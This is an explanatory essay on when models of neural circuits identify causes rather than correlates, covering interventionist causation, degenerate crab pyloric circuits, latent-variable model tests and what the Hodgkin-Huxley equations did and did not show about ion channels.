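# When an explanation of a network identifies causes and not only correlates of its outputs

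## What must an explanation of a network do beyond reproducing its outputs?

A statistical model fitted to past weather records may forecast tomorrow's weather very well without modelling the atmosphere, which produces the weather. Fitz, Hagoort and Petersson (2024), in *Neurobiological Causal Models of Language Processing*, apply this contrast to the brain. They argue that even if a computer model reproduced everything scientists have recorded about how people speak and understand language, this would not guarantee that the brain produces the same behaviour in the same way.

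Researchers in neuroscience often record from a region of the cortex, or from the few dozen nerve cells that control a crab's stomach, and build an artificial network that gives similar outputs. Neuroscientists and philosophers of science both ask what else the network must get right to count as an explanation. Most of their answers require an explanation to identify the causes that produce and limit the behaviour, and to leave out whatever is merely correlated with it.

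### Networks, phenomena and mechanisms

The target system is the biological network that an explanation is about, and a model network is an artificial or simulated network that researchers offer as a stand-in for it. In vision research, the target system is often the ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. The model network is usually a deep neural network, which consists of layers of simple units, and training on large numbers of images sets the strengths of the connections between them. The phenomenon is the specific behaviour or activity that the explanation must account for, such as a monkey's ability to tell a dog from a chair, or the firing of one group of cells when a face appears.

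A mechanism consists of the parts, activities and organisation that together produce a phenomenon. This is close to the minimal definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) draws from many rival ones. The mechanism of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse with which nerve cells signal, includes the cell's membrane, the channels through it, the charged atoms on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. Which parts belong to a mechanism depends on the phenomenon, and much of what a nerve cell contains has no bearing on the pulse.

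Philosophers call a model "phenomenal" if it describes what goes into a mechanism, what modulates it and what comes out, but nothing relevant about the inside. The gas law, for example, describes how a gas expands as it warms, so it cannot also explain the expansion, which has to do with molecules striking the walls of the container. Philosophers disagree about how much of the inside a model must describe. Much of the disagreement is over the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement (3M), under which a model's variables and dependencies must correspond to parts of the mechanism and causal relations among them.

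### What makes something a cause

Much of this debate relies on interventionism, the philosopher James Woodward's 2003 account of causation. On this account, X causes Y if some possible change to X would change Y in some background conditions. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2014), a critical discussion of Woodward's view, words the criterion in much the same way. X and Y are variables, things that can take different values, such as the firing rate of a cell and the tension in a muscle. Where chance plays a part, the change to X need only alter the probabilities of Y's values.

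The change to X has to be of the right kind. An intervention is a change that reaches one factor from outside, so that whatever else then changes does so as a result. The usual illustration, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings on the storm. Anyone who sees a low reading should expect a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does nothing to the weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(X = x) means that an intervention has set X to the value x:

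P(storm | reading = low) ≠ P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

Woodward and fellow philosopher Christopher Hitchcock give four conditions that an intervention on X must meet to test whether X causes Y. The intervention must control X completely, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial without a placebo breaks this condition, because being given a pill may help patients recover even if the drug in it does nothing. Whatever causes the intervention must not affect Y by a separate route, as air pressure would if the experimenter checked it before deciding where to set the barometer needle. Finally, the intervention must leave Y's other causes unchanged.

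A small piece of algebra in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows why recordings alone may not reveal the causes. Let X, Y and Z be the activity of three nerve cells, and suppose that

Y = aX + U

Z = bX + cY + V

where a, b and c are the strengths of the connections, and U and V stand for all influences from elsewhere. Cell X drives both of the other cells, and Y also drives Z. Now substitute the expression for Y into the equation for Z. The result is Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V), or, with d for b + ac and W for cU + V,

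Y = aX + U

Z = dX + W

Y no longer appears in the equation for Z. Read as a causal claim, the new pair of equations describes a circuit in which Y has no effect on Z. Yet both pairs have the same solutions and imply the same correlations among the three cells. If a is 2, b is 1 and c is 3, then d is 7, and raising X by one unit raises Z by 7 under either pair. But if an experimenter holds X fixed and raises Y by one unit, Z rises by 3 if the original pair is right and doesn't change if the new pair is right. On Woodward's view, the causal facts are whatever makes one of these two answers correct.

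The words "in some background conditions" matter because the size of an effect can depend on the state of everything else. Interventionists therefore define an effect relative to a background B. The effect of moving X from x′ to x is the value Y would have under do(X = x) in B, minus the value it would have under do(X = x′) in B. A cell that influences feeding only in a hungry animal is still a cause of feeding. Whether a causal relationship continues to hold as the background changes is a separate question, which Woodward (2009) calls "stability" in *Causation in Biology*.

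Philosophers have objected that interventionism is circular, since an intervention is itself a kind of cause. It is circular in that it cannot reduce causation to something else, but that seems acceptable. To test whether X causes Y, an experimenter needs to know how the intervention works and what else affects Y, but not whether X affects Y. The account also does not depend on what people are able to do, so the moon counts as a cause of the tides although nobody can move it. A more important disagreement is with theories that require a cause to pass energy or some similar quantity along a continuous path to its effect. Unlike interventionism, those theories do not count omissions, such as a gardener's failure to water a plant, as causes. The difference matters a lot in nervous systems, where one cell often activates another by silencing a third that was inhibiting it.

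We can know that something causes an effect without knowing the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out that a randomised trial can show that a drug brings about recovery without showing how.

### Two links that can fail separately

Researchers who use an artificial network to study a brain claim both that their explanation is true of the network and that the network is, in the relevant respects, an accurate model of the organism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between discovering a mechanism within a model and discovering something about the world beyond it.

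An explanation can be wrong about the model network itself. Analysts often train a simple classifier to read some property off a network's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, the property is decodable, but the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and other work in which the classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the property mattered to the network's behaviour. Somebody who concluded from the decoding that the network uses the property to solve its task could therefore be mistaken, even if the network were an excellent model of the brain.

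An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by being right about the network but wrong about the organism it models. Many networks trained to label photographs depend heavily on surface texture, whereas people rely mostly on shape. An analyst could show this dependence in a given network by altering the textures and watching the labels change. The explanation that the network recognises cats by their fur would then be correct, but it would not describe how people recognise cats.

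So evidence for one link is not evidence for the other. Experiments on the model network, however thorough, do not show whether it resembles the organism. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as, at first, only a source of hypotheses about the outside world, which then need independent evidence.

### Prediction, explanation and understanding

One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but these measurements do not explain why the pole is that tall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science pairs this old example with one from brain research: blood flow in the brain increases while people perform mental tasks, but the increase does not necessarily explain how they perform them.

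A model can predict brain activity without explaining how the brain produces it. In 2016 Nai Ding and colleagues presented people with four-word sentences at a steady four words per second and measured the magnetic fields of their brains. The recordings had peaks at four, two and one cycles per second, the rates at which words, phrases and sentences occurred. Ten Oever, Kaushik and Martin (2022), in *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain*, point out that two different models produce all three peaks. One represents sentence structure explicitly, while the other only strings together numerical representations of single words, derived from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. The peaks alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the brain builds phrases and sentences out of words. Ten Oever and colleagues add that a simple diagram of boxes and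 arrows may improve people's understanding of the brain even if it predicts the data rather badly.

Philosophers disagree about how understanding relates to explanation. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, sets out the positions. Randall Beer and co-authors hold that a toy model explains a system if it gives insight into how the system's causes are organised, even if the model is inaccurate. Carl Craver and David Kaplan separate understanding from explanation, and hold that a model can explain a system even if people understand very little of the model. The separation is not complete among philosophers who favour mechanisms, however, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms lists intelligibility among the norms for a good explanation, alongside correctness and relevance. Understanding probably does little to settle the narrower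 question of whether an explanation has the causes right, since a false explanation can be much easier to follow than a true one.

### "Does this model explain?"

Colaço and colleagues, a group of philosophers and neuroscientists, think the question "Do deep networks explain the visual system?" has no answer as it stands. They offer five guidelines for replacing it with better questions.

People disagree about what counts as an explanation. Someone who requires an accurate description of the causes will be harder to satisfy than someone who wants insight. Some philosophers also accept explanations that cite constraints. These include causal constraints, which are relatively fixed causes that limit the possible outcomes without triggering any of them.

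An explanation must also specify which phenomenon it explains. "Vision" covers the conversion of light into electrical signals, the perception of colour, the recognition of objects and much else, and a model may explain one of these but not the others. Two scientists can therefore disagree about whether a network explains vision and both be right, because they have different phenomena in mind. The choice of phenomenon also affects what the model must contain. A network without feedback connections may be enough to model a cell's average response, but researchers had to add such connections to capture how responses unfold over time.

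Next, modellers should specify which features of the model they attribute to the target system, because every model omits some things and distorts others. Nobody believes that a layer of a deep network has as many units as the matching brain area has neurons, so a mismatch in number is no objection to the model. But many modellers do believe that the order of the layers corresponds to the order of areas along the ventral stream, so a mismatch in order is an objection. Sexton and Love (2022) found such a mismatch when they fed recorded brain activity into a network. Activity from even the early visual areas supported the network's performance only if they mapped it to a late layer. Modellers should specify the attributed features before seeing the results, because otherwise they can dismiss any failure as a harmless simplification.

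The remaining guidelines are warnings against all-or-nothing verdicts. Each model explains only part of a phenomenon. A full account of the action potential, for example, draws on models of ion channel structure, equations for the voltage across the membrane, and several other models. Intelligibility also comes in degrees. A complaint that deep networks are unintelligible may refer to the network's own workings or to the statistical mapping that connects its units to the firing of neurons, and progress on one need not help with the other.

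### Why it matters to have the causes right

Woodward describes a causal explanation as one that answers "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. An explanation of the electric field around a charged wire should let a physicist work out what the field would be if the wire carried more charge or were bent into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. Similarly, taking birth control pills does not explain why a man is not pregnant, because he would not be pregnant without them either.

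A doctor choosing a treatment has a question of this kind. Suppose that a drug acts only on cell Y in the three-cell circuit above. Each pair of equations fits the recordings, but one implies that the drug will change the activity of Z and the other implies that it will not. The two pairs also give different predictions for an injury that destroys Y. In *Causation in neuroscience*, Ross and Bassett (2024) write that the field is interested in causes partly because causal information identifies reliable targets for preventing or changing neurological and psychiatric conditions.

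The same difficulty arises in new situations even when nobody intervenes. A forecast based on correlations holds as long as whatever produced them stays in place. A barometer predicts storms well on a hillside but is useless for this in a pressurised cabin, and only someone who knows that air pressure affects both the reading and the storm could have predicted that failure. Causal relationships also have limits. A spring's pull increases in proportion to how far someone stretches it, but only until the spring breaks.

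## Why can a model match every output and still have the wrong mechanism?

The two pairs of equations for three nerve cells implied the same correlations but described different wiring. In a linear network, an experimenter cannot determine the wiring just by testing more inputs and recording the outputs, because a model can give the right output for every possible input and still have the wrong connections.

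### Two networks with identical outputs

Let h(t) be the list of the cells' activities at time step t, x(t) the input and y(t) the output. A linear network follows the equations

h(t+1) = W h(t) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

The matrix W holds the strengths of the connections between cells. B determines how the input reaches the cells, and C how the output depends on them. Now take any matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹, and define new activities g(t) = T h(t). Multiplying the first equation by T, and replacing h(t) with T⁻¹g(t), gives

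g(t+1) = TWT⁻¹ g(t) + TB x(t)

y(t) = CT⁻¹ g(t)

These equations describe another linear network, with connections TWT⁻¹, input weights TB and output weights CT⁻¹. If both networks start at rest, they give the same output y(t) for every input. There are infinitely many choices of T, so infinitely many networks share these outputs.

Suppose that W = [[0.5, 0], [0.4, 0.5]], where each inner bracket lists the influences on one cell. Each cell keeps half of its activity at each step, and cell 1 excites cell 2 with strength 0.4. Cell 2 has no effect on cell 1, so the network is feedforward. With T = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the connections become [[0.9, −0.4], [0.4, 0.1]]. Cell 2 now inhibits cell 1, so the new network has feedback. B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1) do not change, so in both networks the input goes to cell 1 and the output is the activity of cell 2. A single pulse of input has the following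 effects.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (cell 2), both networks | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cell 1, feedforward network | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Cell 1, feedback network | 1 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.425 |
| Cell 1, feedforward network, cell 2 held at zero | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Cell 1, feedback network, cell 2 held at zero | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

Holding cell 2 at zero does not affect cell 1 in the feedforward network, but in the feedback network it removes the inhibition, so cell 1 stays active for longer.

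An experimenter who recorded both cells could also tell these networks apart without intervening, since cell 1 behaves differently in each. But most recordings miss most of the cells in a circuit. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that a network fitted to the recorded part of a circuit can have a different mechanism from the circuit. Information about which cells connect can help. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), only a model with such information recovered the pattern of connections in a simulated zebrafish.

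Brains are nonlinear, and a nonlinear network allows less of this particular freedom. For example, if every cell cuts off negative values at zero, mixing the activities of two cells will usually change the output. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) describes three changes that preserve the outputs of a nonlinear feedforward network: renumbering the cells in a layer, flipping the signs of certain weights, and scaling up the weights into a cell while scaling down the weights out of it. *Synaptic balancing* (2021) describes a change to the weights that does the same for some recurrent networks, which have feedback. Renumbering, flipping and rescaling do not turn a feedforward circuit into one with feedback, so they pose little problem for an explanation.

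However, nobody has a biological circuit's exact output for every input. Researchers have noisy recordings made under a few conditions, and they accept a model that comes close to matching them. Many more circuits can meet that standard than can match every output exactly.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Biologists call it "degeneracy" when different internal arrangements produce the same behaviour. A well-studied example is the pyloric rhythm, which helps drive the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Cells in a small cluster called the stomatogastric ganglion generate this rhythm. A pacemaker group fires a burst of pulses, followed by a cell called LP and then several cells called PY, and in lobsters the cycle repeats about every 1.5 seconds. The pacemaker inhibits LP and PY, and when the inhibition ends they rebound and fire, LP sooner than PY.

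Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set the properties of its cells and synapses to produce this rhythm. They reduced the circuit to three model cells, one each for the pacemaker, LP and PY, with seven synapses between them. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their densities of ion channels. Four of the synapses could take five strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), and the three synapses onto PY could take six. This gave 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of cells and 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synapses, for a total of 20,250,000 circuits. They simulated all of them.

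The cells fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of these circuits, or 20%. For a stricter test, the researchers took recordings from 99 lobsters and measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. On all 15 features, 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of all the circuits, fell within two standard deviations of the lobster average. These included all 150 combinations of cells. Across them, six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero, so a connection that is very strong in one working circuit may be missing from another.

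Rhythms within two standard deviations can differ visibly, so Prinz and colleagues picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively. Most synapses still varied over the whole range within each group. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) uses simpler model cells and has a similar result. Seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their permitted range, even among circuits with closely matched timing.

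*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that a circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has features, so each output must correspond to many circuits. For example, a detailed version of the three-cell pyloric model has 31 conductances, and the cells' firing does not determine all of their values.

Simulations can show that different circuits can produce the same rhythm, but not that animals have such different circuits. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether databases of simulated circuits are suited to showing which circuits animals have. Measurements provide better evidence. In the lecture abstract *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reports that many properties important to the ganglion's activity vary two- to sixfold. That is far less than in the simulations,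 but enough that a value measured in one crab may be badly wrong for the next.

### What heat, acid and potassium reveal

Circuits that behave alike under ordinary conditions may behave differently when perturbed. Morozova, Newstein and Marder (2022), in *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, tested this with real cells in circuits of known design. They linked pairs of crab neurons that were silent in isolation, using a dynamic clamp, a computer that reads each cell's voltage and injects the current that a synapse would carry. Each cell inhibited the other, and the two fired bursts in alternation.

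Two neurons that inhibit each other can alternate in two ways. In "release", the active cell's voltage drops below the threshold at which its synapse works, so it stops inhibiting the other cell, which can then fire. In "escape", the inhibited cell recovers while the other is still active, crosses the threshold and shuts the other cell down. Morozova and colleagues could choose between these mechanisms by moving the threshold. At some settings, the two kinds of circuit did not differ significantly in frequency, spikes per burst or several other measures, although cells were active for about 20% of each cycle in escape circuits and about 42% in release circuits. Still, the researchers think it is practically impossible to identify an unknown circuit's mechanism from its ordinary firing.

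Nine of the 15 release circuits stopped oscillating when warmed from 10°C to 20°C. Escape circuits kept a steady rhythm, except for many whose two cells were poorly matched. Warming made the neurons' spikes smaller, and release circuits depend on spikes to pass on inhibition.

Unlike real currents, the artificial currents in those experiments did not respond to temperature. When the researchers made the currents stronger and faster with warming, both kinds of circuit kept oscillating. Escape circuits sped up a great deal, while release circuits held roughly the same frequency. Warming therefore still distinguished the mechanisms, but by the change in frequency. An experimenter who took continued oscillation as proof of escape would have been wrong about the release circuits. Interpreting a perturbation requires knowing what else in the circuit it changes.

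Intact crab circuits also respond differently to stress, although the underlying differences are harder to identify in them. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the pyloric pacemaker with drugs and heated it from 7°C to 31°C. Above 23°C, some pacemakers sped up, some slowed down and many stopped, apparently in two distinct ways. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, varied pH instead. The pyloric rhythm generally held up between pH 6.1 and 8.8, but at pH 10.4 one animal's rhythm was slow and weak while another's remained strong. Haley and colleagues think differences in conductances between animals are the likely reason.

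In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) built 36 simulated pyloric circuits that produced similar rhythms at 10°C and kept them up to 25°C. Above 25°C, the models failed in different ways. Removing a current could also have very different effects at 10°C and 25°C. In one model, removing a calcium-dependent potassium current only slowed the rhythm at 10°C but silenced the circuit at 25°C. In another, removing a different potassium current disrupted the rhythm at 10°C but did little harm at 25°C. For most of the currents, about half of the models responded differently at the two temperatures. The role of a current therefore depends on the temperature as well as on the circuit, so removing it at one temperature may give the wrong idea of its role at another.

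Such hidden differences could matter in medicine. Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, simulated a neuron with 500 combinations of three conductances at 20 levels of potassium in the surrounding fluid. This potassium level rises during epileptic seizures. Some versions went through the same sequence of firing patterns but switched patterns at different potassium levels. Others matched at low potassium but diverged as it rose. The researchers suggest that such differences may help explain why patients respond differently to epilepsy treatment, though they have shown the differences only in a model of one cell.

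### Good predictions from spurious dynamics

Many researchers fit a latent variable model to recordings of dozens of neurons or more, instead of modeling individual synapses. The model infers hidden quantities, or "latents", from the recorded firing. Researchers hope the latents follow the same course as the activity of the underlying circuit. Nobody can check this directly in an animal, so they check the model's predictions instead. In a standard test called co-smoothing, the model predicts the firing of some neurons from that of others recorded at the same time.

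Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *When predict can also explain*, show that a model can do very well on this test and still contain dynamics that the circuit lacks. They trained a "teacher" network on a small memory task, generated artificial recordings from it and fitted 30 "student" models to them. For students with high scores, a regression could recover the teacher's internal states from the student's, but it often failed to recover the student's from the teacher's, because those students also contained activity that matched nothing in the teacher.

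A simpler teacher shows how the surplus goes unnoticed. This teacher moves around a cycle of four states, and each state sets every neuron's probability of firing. One student had the correct cycle, plus extra states that led into and out of it. The extra states gave the neurons the same firing probabilities as the real ones, so they did not make the student's predictions less accurate.

Dabholkar and Barak propose a second test, few-shot co-smoothing. They freeze the fitted model and use only a few trials to train a new readout, which predicts the firing of a set of neurons from the latents. Suppose the teacher is in a certain state 20 times during these trials, and a neuron fires with probability p in that state. An estimate of p from 20 observations has variance p(1 − p)/20. A student that splits the state into two equally common copies has only ten observations for each copy, so each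 estimate has twice the variance. With enough trials both variances approach zero, which is why the ordinary test doesn't detect the difference. Among students with nearly identical co-smoothing scores, those that did better on the few-shot test had much less surplus activity.

The difference can be large in real data. On recordings from a monkey reaching through mazes, two models had co-smoothing scores of 0.341 and 0.342, where a score of zero is no better than predicting each neuron's average rate. When the readout was trained on only 64 trials, the scores were 0.292 and 0.012.

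Monkey recordings come with no teacher model to compare against, so Dabholkar and Barak compared the models with one another. Activity found in only one model should be hard to recover from the other models' latents. Across four sets of monkey recordings, the activity of models with higher few-shot scores was easier to recover from the other models. This evidence is indirect, because the comparison would miss a spurious feature that all the models shared. The scores are also comparable only between models with the same type of readout.

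The few-shot test seems a good way to find surplus activity, but it cannot distinguish the feedforward and feedback networks in the linear example, because neither has any. Each network has two cells, and the states of either can be calculated exactly from the other's. For example, cell 1 in the feedback network is always the sum of the two cells in the feedforward one. Stimulation data may not remove this ambiguity for latents either. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a model of recordings made during stimulation recovers the hidden states, but only up to a linear transformation and a shift. Holding cell 2 at zero distinguished the two networks because cell 2 was a particular cell, whereas a latent need not correspond to any one cell.

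A model may even give accurate values for the right physical quantities but get their rates of change wrong. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, simulated a nerve cell with the classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations, in which three hidden variables, n, m and h, control the current through the cell's channels. They trained models on the current and voltage alone, then fitted a map from each model's internal state and the voltage to the three variables. In experiments that held the voltage at set values, the map recovered m with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But the rates at which m changed in the models didn't match those given by the equations.

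One reason is that the voltage alone predicted m with an R² of 0.976, so the models' internal states contributed little to the success. Small errors also matter more for a fast variable. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, each variable approaches its equilibrium at a rate of (equilibrium − current value)/τ, where τ is the variable's time constant. An error of 0.01 in the value therefore shifts the rate by 0.002 per millisecond if τ is 5 milliseconds, but by 0.1 per millisecond if τ is 0.1 milliseconds. Zang and colleagues note that other errors in the model's dynamics can cancel this error or add to it, so a good score for the values is a poor guide to the accuracy of the rates.

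### Explaining a family of circuits

A modeller could reply that animals' circuits differ too. If every lobster has its own combination of conductances, no single combination is the mechanism of the pyloric rhythm, and it would be unfair to reject a model for having the wrong one. Perhaps the right explanation describes a family of circuits and what they have in common.

The simulated circuits did have some features in common. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits that met the lobster criteria, and it is also weak in the animals. The fast, medium and slow groups each included every version of LP and PY but used different pacemaker cells, which suggests that the pacemaker largely sets the speed. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) reports that pyloric models tolerate changes to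 their synapses better than changes to the cells' own conductances. In the linear example, every choice of T gives a network with the same eigenvalues, which determine how quickly activity dies away.

A family can also support predictions about individual circuits. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, simulated 7,690 circuits of two mutually inhibiting cells and altered their conductances one or two at a time. Certain combinations of conductances predicted a circuit's response to a given change, even when the other conductances were unknown. Researchers may therefore be able to explain an animal's response without measuring everything in its circuit.

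The features that a family of working circuits shares depend partly on how the candidates were chosen. Prinz and colleagues used only LP and PY cells that fired on the rebound after inhibition, so all their working circuits were bound to have such cells. They did not fix the strength of the LP-to-PY synapse in advance, so its weakness is much more informative. The real family is probably also smaller than the simulated one. Prinz and colleagues suggest that fewer circuits would qualify if they also had to work under the chemicals that modify the rhythm in a living animal. Alonso and Marder found it virtually impossible to choose values at random and get a circuit that tolerated a wide range of temperatures.

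Circuits with the same output can have different mechanisms. The feedforward and feedback networks produce the same output, but cell 2 inhibits cell 1 in only one of them. Escape and release circuits can produce similar rhythms, but their cells switch through different mechanisms. Analysts of artificial networks have a related problem when several circuits within one network seem to account for the same behaviour.

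So the reply works for claims that hold throughout the family. If weakening the pacemaker's inhibition delayed the LP burst in every member, an explanation could include that effect without giving the exact strength of any synapse. If an intervention has opposite effects in different members, researchers have to divide the family or find out which kind of circuit a particular animal has.

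## Which parts of a model must correspond to parts of the system?

An explanation that covers a family of circuits has to leave out whatever varies within the family. Models of a single circuit also leave things out, and many contain terms that correspond to nothing in the animal. The model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M, is a rule for deciding which of these models explain a phenomenon and which only describe it. *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (Kaplan, 2011) defends this requirement for computational models, and *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) extends it to models of how a system changes over time.

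### The mapping requirement

Under 3M, a successful explanatory model meets two conditions:

(a) Its variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon.

(b) The dependencies it posits among those variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

A model can meet these conditions without matching the whole mechanism. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, a critique of 3M, Ross (2015) points out that Kaplan requires only that at least one variable correspond to a component and at least one dependency to a causal relation. Kaplan holds that including more of the relevant detail beyond this minimum makes a model explain better.

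One of Kaplan and Craver's test cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger coordination, from 1985. People can wag their two index fingers in phase, so that both flex together, or in antiphase, so that one flexes while the other extends. If someone starts in antiphase and speeds up, the fingers abruptly switch to moving in phase. Let φ be the difference between the two fingers' positions in their cycles, so that φ is 0 in phase and π in antiphase. The model is

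dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where the ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster. A small deviation ε from antiphase changes at the rate (a − 4b)ε. It dies away while b/a is above 1/4 and grows once b/a is below 1/4, which is when the fingers switch. A deviation from the in-phase pattern changes at the rate −(a + 4b)ε and always dies away, so the fingers do not switch back when the person slows down.

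The model also implies that antiphase movement should recover more and more slowly from a nudge as the switch approaches, and experimenters have found this. Kaplan and Craver still deny that the model explains the switch. The variable φ compares the behaviour of two fingers, and neither a nor b corresponds to anything in the muscles, spinal cord or brain. The model describes a causal relationship, since an experimenter can change the speed and watch the coordination change. But it includes nothing between speed and coordination, so it can't be used to predict, for example, what would happen if a surgeon cut the fibres connecting the brain's hemispheres.

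Their other case is the difference-of-Gaussians model of visual receptive fields. A ganglion cell in the retina may fire more when a spot of light falls at the centre of its patch of the visual field, and less when the spot falls further out. Subtracting a broad bell curve from a narrow one gives this pattern. At distance d from the centre, the response is

R(d) = A₁ exp(−d²/σ₁²) − A₂ exp(−d²/σ₂²)

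For example, with A₁ = 10, σ₁ = 1, A₂ = 3 and σ₂ = 3, the response is 7 at the centre and about −1.7 at a distance of 2.

Fitting the two curves to a cell's responses only summarises those responses. To satisfy 3M, the modeller must also say what each curve corresponds to. The narrow one might be excitation that reaches the cell fairly directly from the light-sensitive cells, and the broad one might be inhibition that horizontal cells spread sideways. If so, silencing the horizontal cells should shrink the broad curve. A good fit can't establish that the broad curve comes from horizontal cells, because amacrine cells, deeper in the retina, also spread inhibition sideways and could produce a curve of the same shape. Whether the equation explains the responses or only describes them therefore depends on what the modeller identifies its terms with and whether that identification is correct.

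### What Hodgkin and Huxley measured and what they fitted

Philosophers have argued most about the equations for the action potential. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, derived them from experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. The total current through the membrane is

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L)

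V is the voltage across the membrane, measured from its resting value, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are currents carried by potassium ions, by sodium ions, and by chloride and other ions that leak through. Each current is a conductance multiplied by a driving force, which is the difference between V and the voltage at which that current reverses.

Hodgkin and Huxley had strong evidence that the sodium current was real. They used a voltage clamp, a feedback circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage, and changed the sodium concentration outside the fibre. When they lowered the concentration far enough, the sodium current changed direction but kept the same time course. This intervention on one kind of ion had the effect expected if sodium carried the current.

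The quantities n, m and h have a different origin. The potassium conductance rises with a delay when the voltage changes, but falls without any delay when the voltage returns. Hodgkin and Huxley found that they could reproduce this with a quantity n that follows a simple equation,

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

if they made the conductance proportional to n⁴. Suppose that n rises from 0 to 1 with time constant τ. After a tenth of τ, n⁴ has reached less than 0.01% of its final value, but if n falls from 1 to 0 instead, n⁴ has already lost a third of its value by then. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted the delay better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication. They could also have described the sodium conductance with one variable and a more complicated equation, and chose two variables, m and h, because these were simpler to apply. The formulas that make α and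 β depend on voltage were among the simplest that fitted.

| Term | What it stood for in 1952 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium current | Flow of sodium ions | Experiments that changed the sodium outside the fibre |
| Potassium current | Flow of potassium ions | Separation of the total current into its parts |
| n, m and h | Perhaps the positions of unseen particles in the membrane | Fit to the conductance curves |
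| Fourth and third powers | Perhaps the number of particles needed | Simplest adequate match to the delay |
| Formulas for α and β | Loosely, the effect of voltage on charged particles | Fit to the estimated rates |

Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that potassium might cross the membrane only where four similar particles occupy a certain region. The variable n in their equations would then be the proportion of particles in the right place. But they offered this only as an illustration and thought it unlikely to be correct. The equations predicted the shape of the action potential, its speed and much else, without being adjusted to fit these results. For example, at low temperature the model fibre needed a displacement of about 6 millivolts to fire, and the real one about 8. Hodgkin and Huxley nevertheless wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they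 had in mind. They expected that equations of a very different form would have done about as well.

Their data did rule out some mechanisms. They had earlier supposed that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a negatively charged carrier molecule, and the steady currents they calculated on that assumption agreed reasonably well with measurements. But the carriers' own movement should have produced a large outward current before the inward one, and the recordings showed none. The sodium conductance also rose steeply with voltage, by a factor of about 2.7 for every 4 millivolts. They inferred from this that some part of the membrane moves as though it had a charge equivalent to about six electrons.

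### What the discovery of ion channels changed

Biologists later found that sodium and potassium ions pass through separate proteins, called ion channels. In the 1970s researchers also measured a current too small for Hodgkin and Huxley to detect, produced by the movement of the channels' own charges. A typical voltage-gated potassium channel has four subunits, each with a charged segment that moves when the voltage changes. This structure closely matches n⁴, with n as the probability that one subunit is in the position that allows the channel to open.

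The sodium channel is a poorer match for m³h. It is a single protein with four unlike domains, whereas m³h would fit three identical activating particles and a separate blocking one. In the equation, h also changes independently of m, but real channels become blocked more readily once they have begun to activate. Biologists learned from these findings which terms corresponded to parts of the system, but the equations and their predictions stayed the same.

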